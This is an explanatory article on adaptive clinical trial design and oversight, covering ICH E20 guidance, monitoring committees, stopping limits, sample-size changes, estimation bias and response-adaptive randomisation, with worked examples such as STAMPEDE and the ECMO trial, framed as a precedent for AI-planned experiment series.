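# Adaptive clinical trials as a precedent for governing sequential experiments, including those planned by AI

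## What an adaptive trial is and who oversees it

A clinical trial is an experiment in which researchers give people a treatment and record what happens to their health. In a traditional trial, the researchers settle the design, carry out the whole study and only then analyse the data. In an adaptive trial, they can change the design while the study is running. They decide beforehand when they will look at the results, which parts of the trial may change, and which results will lead to each change. They may stop early because a drug clearly works, drop a dose that does little, or recruit more patients than planned. Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* that these methods were more than 25 years old, and some are older still.

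Adaptive trials are one long-tried way to let an experimenter react to data while keeping to rules that others approved in advance. The same problem now comes up outside medicine in AI-planned campaigns, which are series of experiments in which an AI system chooses each next experiment from the results so far. People may set the aim and limits of the series, but they do not pick the individual steps.

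### The vocabulary of a trial

The treatments a trial compares are its arms. One of them is usually the control, which may be a placebo or the care that patients would get anyway. Randomisation means letting chance decide which arm each patient joins. Without it, doctors might steer healthier patients towards the new drug, which would then look more effective than it is. Blinding means keeping people from knowing who is in which arm, so that hope or disappointment does not affect how patients behave or how doctors measure the outcome.

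Patients on a useless drug will still sometimes do better than the controls by chance, and concluding from this that the drug works is a type I error. Regulators expect a trial to keep the probability of that error within a set limit, commonly 2.5%, at which about one in forty useless drugs would pass. A trial can also miss a drug that works. Its power is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size when the effect exists, and planners usually aim for 80% or 90%.

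Power depends on the number of patients and the size of the effect, so the planners have to guess the effect before they can choose the number. Suppose half of patients recover on the control and the planners expect 65% to recover on the new drug. For 80% power they need about 170 patients in each arm. If the drug raises recovery only to 60%, which many doctors would still welcome, a trial of that size will detect the benefit less than half the time. The planners would have needed nearly 390 patients in each arm for 80% power. A fixed trial has no planned way to correct the guess once the first patient has enrolled.

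Type I error and power describe how a design would perform if the trial were repeated many times. Statisticians call such properties operating characteristics. Others include the expected number of patients and bias in the estimated effect.

A Bayesian statistician instead asks how probable it is that the drug works, given the data so far. The answer, called the posterior, combines what people believed before the trial with what the trial has found. Suppose a drug helps either 30% or 60% of patients, and doctors initially think the two rates equally likely. Three of the first four patients recover. The probability of that result is about 0.35 if the true rate is 60%, and about 0.08 if it is 30%. Dividing 0.35 by the sum of the two gives a posterior probability of roughly 82% for the higher rate. Researchers can build such probabilities into a trial's rules. In a dose-finding trial of the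 cancer drug ceritinib that Burnett and colleagues describe, each new patient was due the largest dose for which there was less than a 25% probability that the risk of a dose-limiting side effect exceeded 33%. After 19 patients, that probability was 7.3% for a dose of 750 mg, and the investigators chose that dose.

### What counts as adaptive

For years sponsors and regulators had no common principles for adaptive trials, according to the UK government's *ICH E20 Public Consultation* (2025). In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on shared standards, endorsed a draft guideline. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its edition as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). The guideline defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" to some part of the trial in response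 to an interim analysis, in which statisticians examine the participants' data so far while the trial is still running. "Prospectively planned" means that the possible changes must be written in the protocol, the trial's governing document, before the trial begins.

The same change can therefore fall inside or outside the definition. If the protocol includes a rule to drop the weaker of two doses after 200 patients, dropping it then is an adaptation. If there is no such rule, and the trial's monitoring committee proposes an amendment to drop the dose because the interim results surprised it, the change is unplanned and is not an adaptation. A change based entirely on outside information is also excluded, such as when the sponsor replaces the control treatment after a rival trial reports its results. Routine checks on enrolment, data quality and withdrawals do not count either.

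Unplanned changes to a trial are not forbidden, and a committee that sees patients being harmed must act even if the protocol did not foresee the problem. But when people change a trial because of its own results, without a rule set in advance, nobody can calculate how often a trial run that way would give a misleading result. Changes prompted by information from outside the trial are less of a statistical concern, provided the people making them have not also seen the trial's interim results.

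*The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement* (Dimairo, Pallmann and colleagues, 2020), a guide to reporting these trials, sets a slightly later deadline. It counts a change as planned if researchers specified it at the design stage "or at least before" seeing accumulating data by treatment group. A sponsor could therefore write a rule after enrolment had started, as long as it had not yet seen those data. ICH's deadline is easier for an outsider to check because it requires only the dates of the protocol and the trial's start, whereas checking the ACE deadline requires proof of who had seen which data when the rule was written.

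The definition from Dimairo and colleagues also requires that changes preserve the trial's validity and integrity, so setting a rule in advance is not enough. The "3+3" design, the most common method of finding a safe dose of a cancer drug, shows the difference. Doctors treat three patients at one dose and count the serious side effects, then treat three more at the same dose or the next one up. When too many patients have serious side effects, the doctors stop and recommend the dose below. The design fits ICH's wording because its rule is fixed in advance. Burnett and colleagues nonetheless call such methods seriously flawed and doubt that they meet the standard of validity, because the rule has no stated target level of risk and the recommended dose can be far from the one that doctors wanted.

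The FDA draft covers five kinds of adaptation:

- Early stopping ends the trial at an interim analysis, either because the evidence of benefit is already compelling or because the treatment is unlikely to prove effective.
- Sample size adaptation changes the number of patients when the assumptions behind the original number turn out to be wrong.
- Population selection restricts later enrolment to a group that seems more likely to benefit, such as patients with a particular genetic marker.
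- Treatment selection carries only some of the doses or drugs forward to the next stage.
- Adaptation of allocation changes each new patient's chance of joining each arm, and in response-adaptive randomisation (RAR) the chances follow the outcomes of earlier patients.

Dimairo and colleagues list other kinds of adaptation, such as changing the trial's main hypothesis, and note that the literature does not classify adaptive designs consistently. A single trial may combine several kinds.

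Adaptation is not always worth the trouble. If patients enrol quickly and their outcomes take a year to appear, the trial will be full before there are any results to respond to. Adapting a trial can also make standard statistical methods unreliable. ICH warns that if researchers choose a new sample size after seeing the interim effect, then analyse the trial as if the size had been fixed, the probability of a type I error can more than double. Stopping early for success exaggerates the benefit, because a trial is most likely to stop when its results happen to be extreme. Statisticians can correct for much of this, but they need a rule, written beforehand, that specifies what the researchers would have done had the data come out differently.

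### How firmly the rules bind

An adaptation rule specifies how a trial should change in response to interim results. Some rules are binding, which means the final statistics are valid only if researchers follow them. Researchers may override a non-binding rule and still control the type I error.

ICH's example in the FDA draft is a trial of two doses, with a rule to continue with whichever works better. At the interim analysis the doses look equally effective, but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. It would then be sensible to continue with the lower dose, even if the higher one looked slightly more effective. ICH therefore generally recommends statistical methods that allow departures from the rule, and asks the planners to outline in advance what might lead to one. The type I error still stays under its limit whichever dose goes forward, because the statisticians fix beforehand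 how they will combine the data from before and after the interim analysis, and they account for the choice between two doses. If a method requires strict adherence to the rule, the planners have to state that in the protocol.

How much the planners must write down depends on the trial's purpose. A confirmatory trial supplies the evidence a regulator uses to judge whether a treatment works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Exploratory trials come earlier and help developers choose a dose, a group of patients and an outcome to measure. If an exploratory trial produces a false lead, a separate trial can usually expose it later. ICH therefore accepts more adaptations in exploratory trials, and sometimes accepts general principles instead of an exact rule. In confirmatory trials, it wants adaptations to be few and simple, and it does not accept them as a substitute for proper dose-finding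 beforehand.

Burnett and colleagues describe an exploratory trial of the cancer drug rViscumin that allowed this kind of latitude. The investigators were looking for the dose at which about 20% of patients would have a dose-limiting side effect. They started at 10 nanograms per kilogram and raised the dose quickly while side effects stayed mild. The eleventh patient, who received 4,000, was the first to have a reaction they classed as dose-limiting. From then on, they used a statistical model, fitted to all the data so far, to recommend each dose. The doctors did not always give the dose the design prescribed. Once, they gave another patient 3,200 instead of 4,000 to learn more about how the body handled the drug. They and the trial's steering committee had the final say. They stopped after 37 patients and chose 5,600, which had an estimated 16% risk of a dose-limiting side effect. In a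 confirmatory trial with a binding rule, departing from the prescribed dose in this way could have made the result invalid.

### Who controls what

A written rule would not be enough if the people who wrote it could also watch the results come in. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, often has a lot of money at stake. Investigators, the doctors who run the trial at each hospital, have their own hopes for the result. In a confirmatory trial, different people therefore usually write the rule, see the data and make the final judgement.

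| Party | What it controls | Sees results by arm during the trial? |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Writes the protocol and its adaptation rules; decides whether to act on recommendations | Normally no |
| Investigators | Enrol, treat and assess the patients | No |
| Ethics committee | Approves the protocol and consent form before enrolment, and significant amendments later | Normally no |
| Independent statisticians | Carry out the interim analyses and report to the monitoring committee | Yes |
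| Independent data monitoring committee (IDMC) | Recommends whether to continue, stop or change the trial | Yes |
| Regulator | Advises on or objects to the design; judges the evidence afterwards | Normally no |

An adaptive trial depends on the independent data monitoring committee (IDMC) more than on any other part of this arrangement. Many confirmatory trials already have one to protect patients, and an adaptive design gives it a second job. ICH advises that committee members have no conflict of interest and no other role in the trial, and that at least one be a statistician who knows the methods in use. It also advises members to discuss the adaptation rules with the sponsor before the trial starts, so that they understand and support the rules.

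The sponsor decides whether to follow the IDMC's recommendations, generally through staff who are separate from the trial team and do not see the interim figures. If the IDMC recommends stopping early, it may share the key results to help the sponsor decide. The figures are otherwise kept secret because investigators who heard that the drug was doing poorly so far might enrol fewer patients or let more of them drop out, even though the difference could still be due to chance.

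An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, does most of its work before anyone enrols. That work includes reviewing the consent form. For an adaptive trial, ICH asks that the form cover the possibility of changes during the trial and the reasons for them, so a patient agrees to a range of possible trials and cannot know which one will take place.

Regulators are involved before and after the trial. Sponsors discuss the design with them beforehand, and under the FDA draft must give "a clear and compelling justification" for adapting at all, including a comparison with non-adaptive alternatives. Companies and European industry groups praised the draft overall but objected that they would have to do more to defend an adaptive design than a fixed one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). The European Medicines Agency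 undertook to send the comments to ICH's expert group (*Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs*). E20 was not among the guidelines listed as having moved forward by June 2026 (Eglovitch, 2026, *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*). Until ICH agrees a final version, each region's existing guidance stays in force.

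## Planning interim looks and rules for stopping

In the 1970s, cancer researchers commonly looked at the results of unfinished trials without any rule for when to stop. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) described a survey of 40 trials. Investigators in 33 of them had analysed results while the trial was running, typically every four to six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

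### How repeated looks mislead

Statisticians usually compare two arms by calculating a Z value, which is the difference between the arms divided by its standard error, a measure of how much that difference would vary by chance. If the treatments are equally good, Z falls outside ±1.96 in 5% of trials (2.5% in each direction), so researchers who test once with that limit have a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist.

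If they test five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as Z passes the limit, Pocock put the risk of a false positive at 14%. With ten tests it is 19%, with a hundred it is 37%, and someone who never stops testing is certain to get a false positive eventually. Five tests on separate sets of patients would give 23%. The figure for a single trial is lower because each analysis includes all the earlier data, so the five results tend to agree.

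In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulated a trial in which both treatments had a 30% success rate. When each arm had 143 patients, treatment had succeeded for 45 in one arm and 29 in the other. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large between equally good treatments, was 0.042. A researcher using the ordinary 5% threshold could have stopped there and concluded that one treatment was better. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but the arms were much larger, so the p-value had risen to 0.212.

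### Stricter limits at each look

The usual repair is a group sequential design, in which researchers analyse the data after each planned group of patients and use stricter limits than ±1.96. They choose the limits so that the total risk of a false positive over all the looks is 5%. The two best-known sets of limits are Pocock's, which stay the same at every look, and O'Brien and Fleming's, which start very high and fall as data accumulate. With five looks, O'Brien and Fleming's limit at look k is 2.04 multiplied by the square root of 5/k.

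| Look | Share of planned data | Pocock limit for Z | O'Brien–Fleming limit for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 4.56 (p = 0.000005) |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 3.23 (p = 0.0013) |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 2.63 (p = 0.008) |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 2.28 (p = 0.023) |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 2.04 (p = 0.041) |

Pocock tried his limit on data from a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, treating it as if the investigators had planned five looks. Z did not reach even 1.96 at the first four. At the fifth, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other, which gives a Z of 2.06. That result is inconclusive under Pocock's limit but just passes O'Brien and Fleming's. Anyone who could choose between the two limits after seeing the data could therefore have decided whether the trial was conclusive.

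The choice also affects the size of the trial. Suppose the planners want 90% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely patients' outcomes vary). A fixed design needs 168 patients. By Pocock's figures, a trial with five looks needs at most 203, but averages 115 if the drug has the planned effect, because many trials stop early. That average is 31% fewer patients than the fixed design needs for the same power. The same calculation for the O'Brien–Fleming limits gives a 25% reduction.

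| Design | Largest possible trial | Average size if the planned effect is real | Average size if there is no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 168 | 168 | 168 |
| Five looks, Pocock | 203 | 115 | 198 |
| Five looks, O'Brien–Fleming | 173 | 126 | 171 |

Pocock's limits require fewer patients on average than O'Brien and Fleming's when the drug works as well as hoped, but more when it does not. O'Brien and Fleming's limits add only about 3% to the maximum trial size and keep the final test close to an ordinary one. They also make it very hard to stop after only the first few dozen patients. Looking more often helps little. In Pocock's figures, a single interim look saves about 70% as many patients as five-look testing, and testing after every pair of patients requires an average of 117 patients, slightly more than with five looks.

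### Moving the looks

Both sets of limits assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks, but trials rarely keep to that schedule. For example, the IDMC might not be able to meet until 53% of the data are in, when the plan was for 50%. To allow for this, the planners choose an alpha-spending function before the trial, which specifies how much of the permitted type I error (alpha) may have been used by the time any given fraction of the data has arrived. The statisticians then use the function to calculate the limit for each look from the fraction actually reached.

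The simplest function spends the error budget in proportion to the data collected. With a budget of 2.5% for wrongly finding a benefit, the researchers can spend up to 0.5% by the time a fifth of the data are in and 1.25% by the halfway point. For looks at 20%, 50% and 100% of the data, the one-sided p-value has to be below 0.0050, 0.0087 and 0.0161 respectively. If the second look slips to 53%, the researchers can spend up to 1.325% by then, and its limit shifts slightly. If the committee instead keeps the original schedule but later needs an extra look at 75%, the first two limits stay the same, the new one is 0.0102 and the final one tightens to 0.0124.

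Planners can choose a function that closely imitates Pocock's limits or O'Brien and Fleming's. The guarantee holds only if the timing of the looks does not depend on the results. If a committee adds a look because the last result came close to the limit, it creates another opportunity for a chance result to cross the limit, which the calculation did not allow for. Statisticians have also developed always-valid tests, which permit unlimited looks, but drug trials usually have a few scheduled ones.

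### Stopping for futility

The limits described so far give almost no protection to patients in a trial of a useless drug, because the trial will nearly always run to its full size. To stop such trials early, planners add a futility rule, often based on conditional power, which is the probability that the trial will end in a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the remaining patients.

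Niewczas, Kunz and König (2019), in *Interim analysis incorporating short‐ and long‐term binary endpoints*, set out the two usual assumptions for calculating conditional power. One is that later patients will show the same effect as earlier ones. Conditional power is then 1 − Φ((1.96 − Z/√t)/√(1 − t)), where Z is the interim test statistic, t is the fraction of the data collected and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If Z is 0.5 at the halfway point, conditional power is 4%. The other assumption is that the drug has the effect the planners hoped for. In a trial designed for 80% power, conditional power is then 39% for the same data.

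Committees often consider stopping a trial when its conditional power falls below 10% or 20%. Conditional power depends on the treatment effect assumed for the rest of the trial, but Niewczas and colleagues showed that planners can convert a threshold under one assumption into a threshold under another that stops exactly the same trials. In their simulations of a 400-patient trial, with an interim look when a quarter of the final outcomes were known, thresholds of up to about 50% under the hoped-for effect reduced power only slightly.

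A futility rule cannot increase type I errors, since it never leads to a claim that a drug works. It can reduce power, because it may stop a trial of an effective drug that had poor early results. Regulators prefer the rule to be non-binding. The SHINE trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke, which Ciolino and colleagues describe, had a non-binding futility rule and four planned interim analyses. At the first, after about 500 patients, the committee would have considered stopping only if the arms were almost identical, with a p-value of at least 0.949. By the fourth, the threshold had fallen to 0.293. The trial stopped after that analysis with 1,151 of its 1,400 planned patients. About 21% had a good outcome in each arm. The cautious early thresholds reduced the risk of abandoning an effective treatment too soon, but they also meant that most of the patients had enrolled before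 the trial stopped.

### Dropping arms in stages

Futility rules save more when several treatments share one trial. In a multi-arm multi-stage design, researchers compare each treatment with the same control arm and stop enrolling patients in the arms that fall behind. STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial in the UK and Switzerland, began in October 2005 with five treatment arms, each adding one or two drugs to standard hormone therapy. The control arm received hormone therapy alone and enrolled twice as many patients as any other arm because its data counted in every comparison.

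The investigators ultimately wanted to know whether patients lived longer, but finding out would take years, so for three interim stages they used failure-free survival, the time until the cancer progressed, a blood marker rose or the patient died of the disease. They measured the benefit as a hazard ratio, which compares the rate of such events in two arms. They hoped for 0.75, a rate one quarter lower than in the control arm. For an arm to continue, its hazard ratio had to be below 1.00 at the first stage, 0.92 at the second and 0.89 at the third. The early cut-offs were deliberately lenient. A drug with no effect had a 50% chance of passing the first one, while a drug with the hoped-for effect had a 95% chance of passing each.

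In *Flexible trial design in practice*, Sydes, Parmar and colleagues (2012) put a drug's chance of passing every stage, including the final test of survival, at 83% if it has the hoped-for effect and 1.3% if it is useless. With five useless drugs, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 6.5%. The 1.3% figure assumes that the committee always follows the cut-offs. If it kept every failing arm open, the figure would rise towards the 2.5% allowed at the final test.

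The first interim analysis, in March 2010, led to no changes. At the second, a year later, the IDMC reviewed data on 2,043 patients. The hazard ratio for the anti-inflammatory drug celecoxib was 0.98, well above the 0.92 cut-off, as James, Sydes and colleagues (2012) reported in *Celecoxib plus hormone therapy versus hormone therapy alone for hormone-sensitive prostate cancer*. After two years, 51% of patients in each arm were alive and free of failure. The IDMC recommended closing both arms that included celecoxib.

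On 6 April 2011 the trial's steering committee agreed to close two arms, celecoxib alone and celecoxib with zoledronic acid, and by that afternoon staff had stopped the computer from assigning patients to either. The closure needed no new approval from the regulator or the ethics committee because the protocol already provided for dropping arms. The steering committee released the results for celecoxib alone but withheld those for the combination because zoledronic acid was still being tested in two other arms. Recruitment hardly changed, with 47 patients in the four weeks before the closure and 42 in the four weeks after.

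One weakness of the design is that it relies on an early outcome. James and colleagues argued that a drug was unlikely to prolong life if it did not first delay failure. If they were wrong about a particular drug, the trial could have dropped it even though it prolonged life. The trial could also have dropped an arm that still looked mildly helpful, since a hazard ratio of 0.90 would have missed the third cut-off. In return, the investigators could concentrate new patients on stronger candidates. Docetaxel, one of the drugs in the original arms, went on to show major improvements in survival and helped change practice worldwide, according to *Adding Celecoxib With or Without Zoledronic Acid for Hormone-Naïve Prostate Cancer*.

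### Changing the sample size

Interim data sometimes suggest that a trial is too small, perhaps because the planners misjudged how much outcomes vary between patients or how often patients recover without the new drug. Statisticians can usually correct such mistakes without seeing which patients are in which arm, and the FDA draft recommends that they do so. Changing the trial's size because of the drug's apparent effect is riskier.

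An ordinary final test pools all the patients, so the weight of the first stage depends on the size of the second. Suppose a researcher adds only a handful of patients if the first-stage Z is comfortably above 1.96, and thousands if it is not. In the first case, the early result, even if due to luck, decides the final one. In the second, the new patients far outnumber the old ones, so the researcher has, in effect, a fresh trial. A useless drug therefore has two chances of about 2.5% each to pass, or nearly 5% in total. More carefully designed rules can more than double the error rate.

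A combination test removes this opportunity by fixing the weights before the trial starts. The statisticians calculate one Z value from the first-stage patients and another from the second-stage patients, and combine them:

Z = √w1·Z1 + √w2·Z2, with w1 + w2 = 1.

In the earlier example, the planners expect a drug to raise recovery from 50% to 65% and plan for 170 patients in each arm. They schedule an interim analysis after 85 patients per arm and set both weights at 0.5. At that analysis, 42 control patients and 51 patients on the drug have recovered, so Z1 is 1.39. The benefit looks closer to 10 percentage points than 15, and the IDMC recommends enlarging the second stage from 85 patients per arm to 305. In the enlarged stage, 152 control patients and 177 on the drug recover, so Z2 is 2.03. The final value is 0.707 × 1.39 + 0.707 × 2.03 = 2.42, which is above 1.96, so the trial succeeds.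 With 85 patients per arm in the second stage and the same recovery rates, Z2 would have been about 1.07 and the final value 1.74, below the threshold.

If the drug does nothing, Z1 follows the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Whatever new size the committee picks after seeing Z1, Z2 follows the same distribution, because it comes only from new patients and the statisticians divide by the standard error for the number actually enrolled. Z1 can affect how many patients join the second stage, but not their outcomes. The weighted sum therefore has a mean of 0 and a variance of w1 + w2, which is 1, and it exceeds 1.96 in 2.5% of trials, so the test is valid. If the weights were based on the final sample sizes, they would depend on Z1 and this argument would fail.

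The second-stage data must be new. Suppose the main outcome is recovery after a year, and the committee has already seen four-month results for some patients whose one-year results are still to come. Those patients belong in the first stage, since their early results may have influenced the decision. If the trial can also stop for success at the interim analysis, the planners need group sequential limits instead of 1.96.

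In the example, fixed weights give the 610 patients of the second stage no more total weight than the 170 of the first. The loss is small here, since an ordinary pooled test would have given 2.44, but it grows if the stages turn out very unequal in size or the later patients respond differently. A larger trial can also reach significance with a smaller benefit. The arms in the example finish about 9 percentage points apart, while the planners had hoped for 15. ICH therefore wants planners to consider beforehand whether such an effect would matter to patients.

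The same test works for other changes. Dimairo and colleagues cite a trial of the drug crofelemer in which researchers compared several doses with a placebo, took the best dose into a second stage, and combined the p-values from the two stages in this way. They also corrected for choosing among several doses. A related method, the conditional error principle, can cover unplanned changes.

### What early stopping costs

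Stopping limits control how often a useless drug passes, but they do not correct the estimated effect of a drug that works. In the half-standard-deviation example with Pocock's limits, the first look comes after about 40 patients. With so few patients, the observed difference must be at least 0.76 standard deviations to cross the limit, so every trial that stops there for benefit overstates the true difference of 0.5. About one trial in five stops at this look for benefit, and the average observed difference in those trials is 0.93. Trials that continue past a look tend to underestimate the effect.

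Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, cite several who consider the bias small, including some who argue that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, should include those that stopped early. They have a good case, because excluding those trials would discard the overestimates and keep the underestimates. But a health service deciding whether to pay for a drug may have only one trial, and if that trial stopped at its first look, there are no other results to offset the bias in its estimate.

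Several corrections exist, though researchers rarely use them. One is the median-unbiased estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low over all the ways the trial could have gone. Statisticians find it by looking for the effect size at which a result at least as strong as the observed one would occur half the time, often counting any earlier stop for benefit as stronger than any later one. If a trial stops at its first look, this calculation returns the uncorrected figure.

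Conditional estimates deal with that case by considering only trials that stop at the same look. One method would turn an observed difference of 0.93 in the example into the correct 0.5, but it is very unstable. An observed difference of 0.82, just above the limit, would become about −0.8, as if the drug did serious harm. Robertson and colleagues advise researchers to choose the estimate in the analysis plan, before they know which one makes the drug look best, and to prefer estimates that remove or reduce bias.

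When a trial stops, some enrolled patients will not yet have had their final assessment, and their later results offer a partial check on the interim result. A Brazilian trial of thrombectomy, the mechanical removal of a clot after a stroke, stopped at its first interim look with results from 174 of 690 planned patients. Ciolino and colleagues report that the odds of a better outcome were 2.24 times as high with the procedure, and 2.28 times as high when all 221 enrolled patients were included. The similarity was reassuring, although the second estimate still had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 1.41 to 3.69. ICH asks sponsors to report both analyses.

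When a trial stops early, fewer patients enroll, and no formula can replace the safety data the others would have provided. Investigators stopped a trial of vitamin E in premature babies at about half its planned size because the treatment seemed to reduce bleeding in the skull. Robertson and colleagues recount that a later review found vitamin E also increased the risk of sepsis, which the trial had failed to identify. In its draft, the FDA therefore tells planners to delay the first look until there will be enough patients, followed for long enough, to judge the risks. That requirement may rule out stopping early for benefit in trials of preventive vaccines, or of drugs that people will take for years for non-life-threatening conditions.

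## Choosing a rule that shifts patients towards better treatments

Stopping for futility or dropping an arm spares patients a poor treatment only once the evidence against it is fairly strong. Until then, a trial with fixed randomisation keeps assigning the same share of patients to each arm, even when one is well ahead. Response-adaptive randomisation (RAR) starts earlier, using outcomes as they come in to gradually raise new patients' chances of getting the treatment that is doing better.

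Trials that use RAR usually open with a burn-in, a period of fixed randomisation that supplies the first results. A computer then applies a formula from the protocol to the results so far to set the odds for the next patient or group of patients. *A Bayesian comparative effectiveness trial in action* describes a trial of four drugs in which 20 of the first 80 participants joined each arm, and the odds then changed every 13 weeks. Different formulas can produce very different odds from the same results.

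### From results to odds

Under the oldest rule, which William Thompson published in 1933, the next patient's chance of getting a treatment equals the probability, given the data, that the treatment is the better one. Suppose 6 of 10 patients have recovered on a new drug and 3 of 10 on the control. If every recovery rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at the start (a uniform prior), the posterior after s recoveries and f failures is a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution. The posterior is then Beta(7, 5) for the drug and Beta(4, 8) for the control, and the probability that the drug's rate is higher is 0.90. The 21st patient therefore has a 90% chance of getting the drug, although Z for these 20 results is only about 1.4.

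Peter Thall and Kyle Wathen proposed a way to damp this reaction in 2007. If P is Thompson's probability, their rule gives the drug with probability

P^c / (P^c + (1 − P)^c).

This is Thompson's rule when c = 1 and equal randomisation when c = 0. With c = 1/2, the 90% in the example falls to 75%. They also suggested letting c grow during the trial, with c = i/(2n) for patient i of n. In a trial of 200, the 21st patient would then have a 53% chance of getting the drug.

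The randomised play-the-winner rule needs no probability model. An urn starts with one ball for each treatment. For each patient, the computer draws a ball to choose the treatment, then puts it back. If the patient does well, the computer adds a ball for the same treatment, and otherwise it adds one for the other treatment. After the 20 results above, the urn holds 14 balls for the drug (the original, six for its recoveries and seven for the control's failures) and 8 for the control, so the next patient has a 64% chance of getting the drug.

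Other rules start from a target for the final split. Write p1 and p0 for the recovery rates on the drug and the control, q1 and q0 for the failure rates, and N1 and N0 for the numbers of patients. The variance of the observed difference is p0q0/N0 + p1q1/N1. For a fixed total number of patients, it is smallest, and power is highest, when the drug's share is

√(p1q1) / (√(p0q0) + √(p1q1)).

Neyman allocation places more patients in the arm whose outcomes vary more, which can be the worse arm. If the success rates are 70% and 90%, only 40% of patients get the better treatment. The worse arm gets more patients whenever the two success rates add up to more than 100%.

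William Rosenberger and colleagues therefore posed a different problem in 2001. They held the variance fixed and minimised the expected number of failures, q0N0 + q1N1. At the minimum, each arm's size is proportional to the square root of its success rate, so the drug's share is

√p1 / (√p0 + √p1).

This target split always favours the better treatment, but only mildly. Nobody knows the true rates during the trial, so the computer uses the current estimates instead and steers the actual split towards the target with a biased coin.

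| Rule, after 6 of 10 recoveries on the drug and 3 of 10 on the control | Chance or target share for the drug |
|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50% |
| Neyman target | 52% |
| Thall–Wathen, c = i/(2n), trial of 200 | 53% |
| Rosenberger target | 59% |
| Randomised play-the-winner | 64% |
| Thall–Wathen, c = 1/2 | 75% |
| Thompson | 90% |

### The ECMO trial

In 1985, doctors in Michigan reported using the play-the-winner urn to test extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Their patients were critically ill newborn babies. The first baby got ECMO and lived. The second got conventional treatment and died. Both results added a ball for ECMO, so the third baby had a 75% chance of getting it. That baby and the next nine all got ECMO and lived, so the trial ended with eleven survivors on ECMO and only one control patient.

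The lopsided result was one reason for a second trial, which used fixed randomisation. Its doctors reported in 1989 that four of the ten babies on conventional treatment had died, while all nine who got ECMO in the randomised phase had survived. The first trial gave only one baby the worse treatment but did not settle the question, and ten more babies received that treatment in the second.

Because of this episode, investigators made little use of RAR for the next 20 years, and theoretical work slowed too, as Robertson, Lee and colleagues recount in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2023). One exception, a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, used the same urn but added a burn-in to avoid such an imbalance. The statisticians Michael Proschan and Scott Evans still cited the ECMO trial in 2020 when they advised against RAR. The trial is weak evidence against RAR in general,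 because the trouble came from starting to adapt at once with only two balls in the urn. With ten balls for each treatment at the start, the third baby's chance of getting ECMO would have been 55%.

### Sending patients to the worse arm

If a rule reacts quickly to early results, most of a trial's patients can end up on the worse treatment by chance. Thall and colleagues simulated trials of up to 200 patients and found that Thompson's rule had up to a 43% chance of putting over 20 more patients on the worse arm than on the better. Robertson and colleagues replied that few people had calculated this risk for any other rule. They simulated each rule 10,000 times, without early stopping, for treatments with success rates of 25% and 35%. Such a trial has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference with 200 patients, while equal randomisation with 654 patients has an 80% chance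 of detecting it.

| Rule | Average surplus on the better arm (200 patients) | Chance of a large imbalance towards the worse arm (200 / 654 patients) | Average successes (200 / 654 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each patient | 0 | 6.9% / 0.5% | 60 / 196 |
| Permuted blocks | 0 | 0% / 0% | 60 / 196 |
| Thompson | 95 | 13.7% / 4.2% | 65 / 220 |
| Thall–Wathen, c = 1/2 | 74 | 8.5% / 1.1% | 64 / 215 |
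| Thall–Wathen, c = i/(2n) | 50 | 3.8% / 1.0% | 63 / 210 |
| Randomised play-the-winner | 14 | 1.1% / 0% | 61 / 199 |
| Rosenberger target, biased coin | 17 | 0.3% / 0% | 61 / 199 |
| Everyone on the better arm | 200 | 0% / 0% | 70 / 229 |

A large imbalance here means that the worse arm has more patients than the better arm by over 10% of the trial's total. Thall's warning clearly holds for Thompson's rule, which gives at least 191 patients the worse treatment in one in forty of the simulated 200-patient trials. The cautious rules almost never produce so extreme a split, but they add only about one success in 200 patients. The trade-off is better in the larger trial, where Thompson's rule produces 24 extra successes on average and the risk of a large imbalance falls to about 4%.

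The risk also shrinks as the gap between treatments widens. In trials of 200 patients with a control rate of 25%, once the better treatment's rate passed about 40%, every RAR rule tested was less likely than assignment by coin toss to put many more patients on the worse arm. This comparison is generous to RAR, though, because most trials use permuted blocks, which even up the arms after every small group of patients and so prevent large imbalances.

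The cautious rules are not safe in every trial either. Robertson, Lee and colleagues reported in *Rejoinder* (2023), after the commentator Alessandra Giovagnoli raised the point, that the play-the-winner urn had a 14.2% chance of a large imbalance in a trial of 200 patients with success rates of 75% and 85%. When most patients do well on either treatment, the urn mainly gains balls for whichever treatment it has just supplied, so an early run of draws for one treatment makes further draws of it more likely. Planners who test a rule at only one pair of success rates could easily miss this problem.

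### Losing power

A trial with unequal arms also gives less information, because the estimate for the smaller arm is imprecise. If outcomes vary equally in both arms, a 60:40 split needs about 4% more patients than an equal split for the same precision, a 2:1 split needs 12.5% more, and a 90:10 split needs nearly three times as many. RAR also makes the split vary from one trial to the next, which further reduces power.

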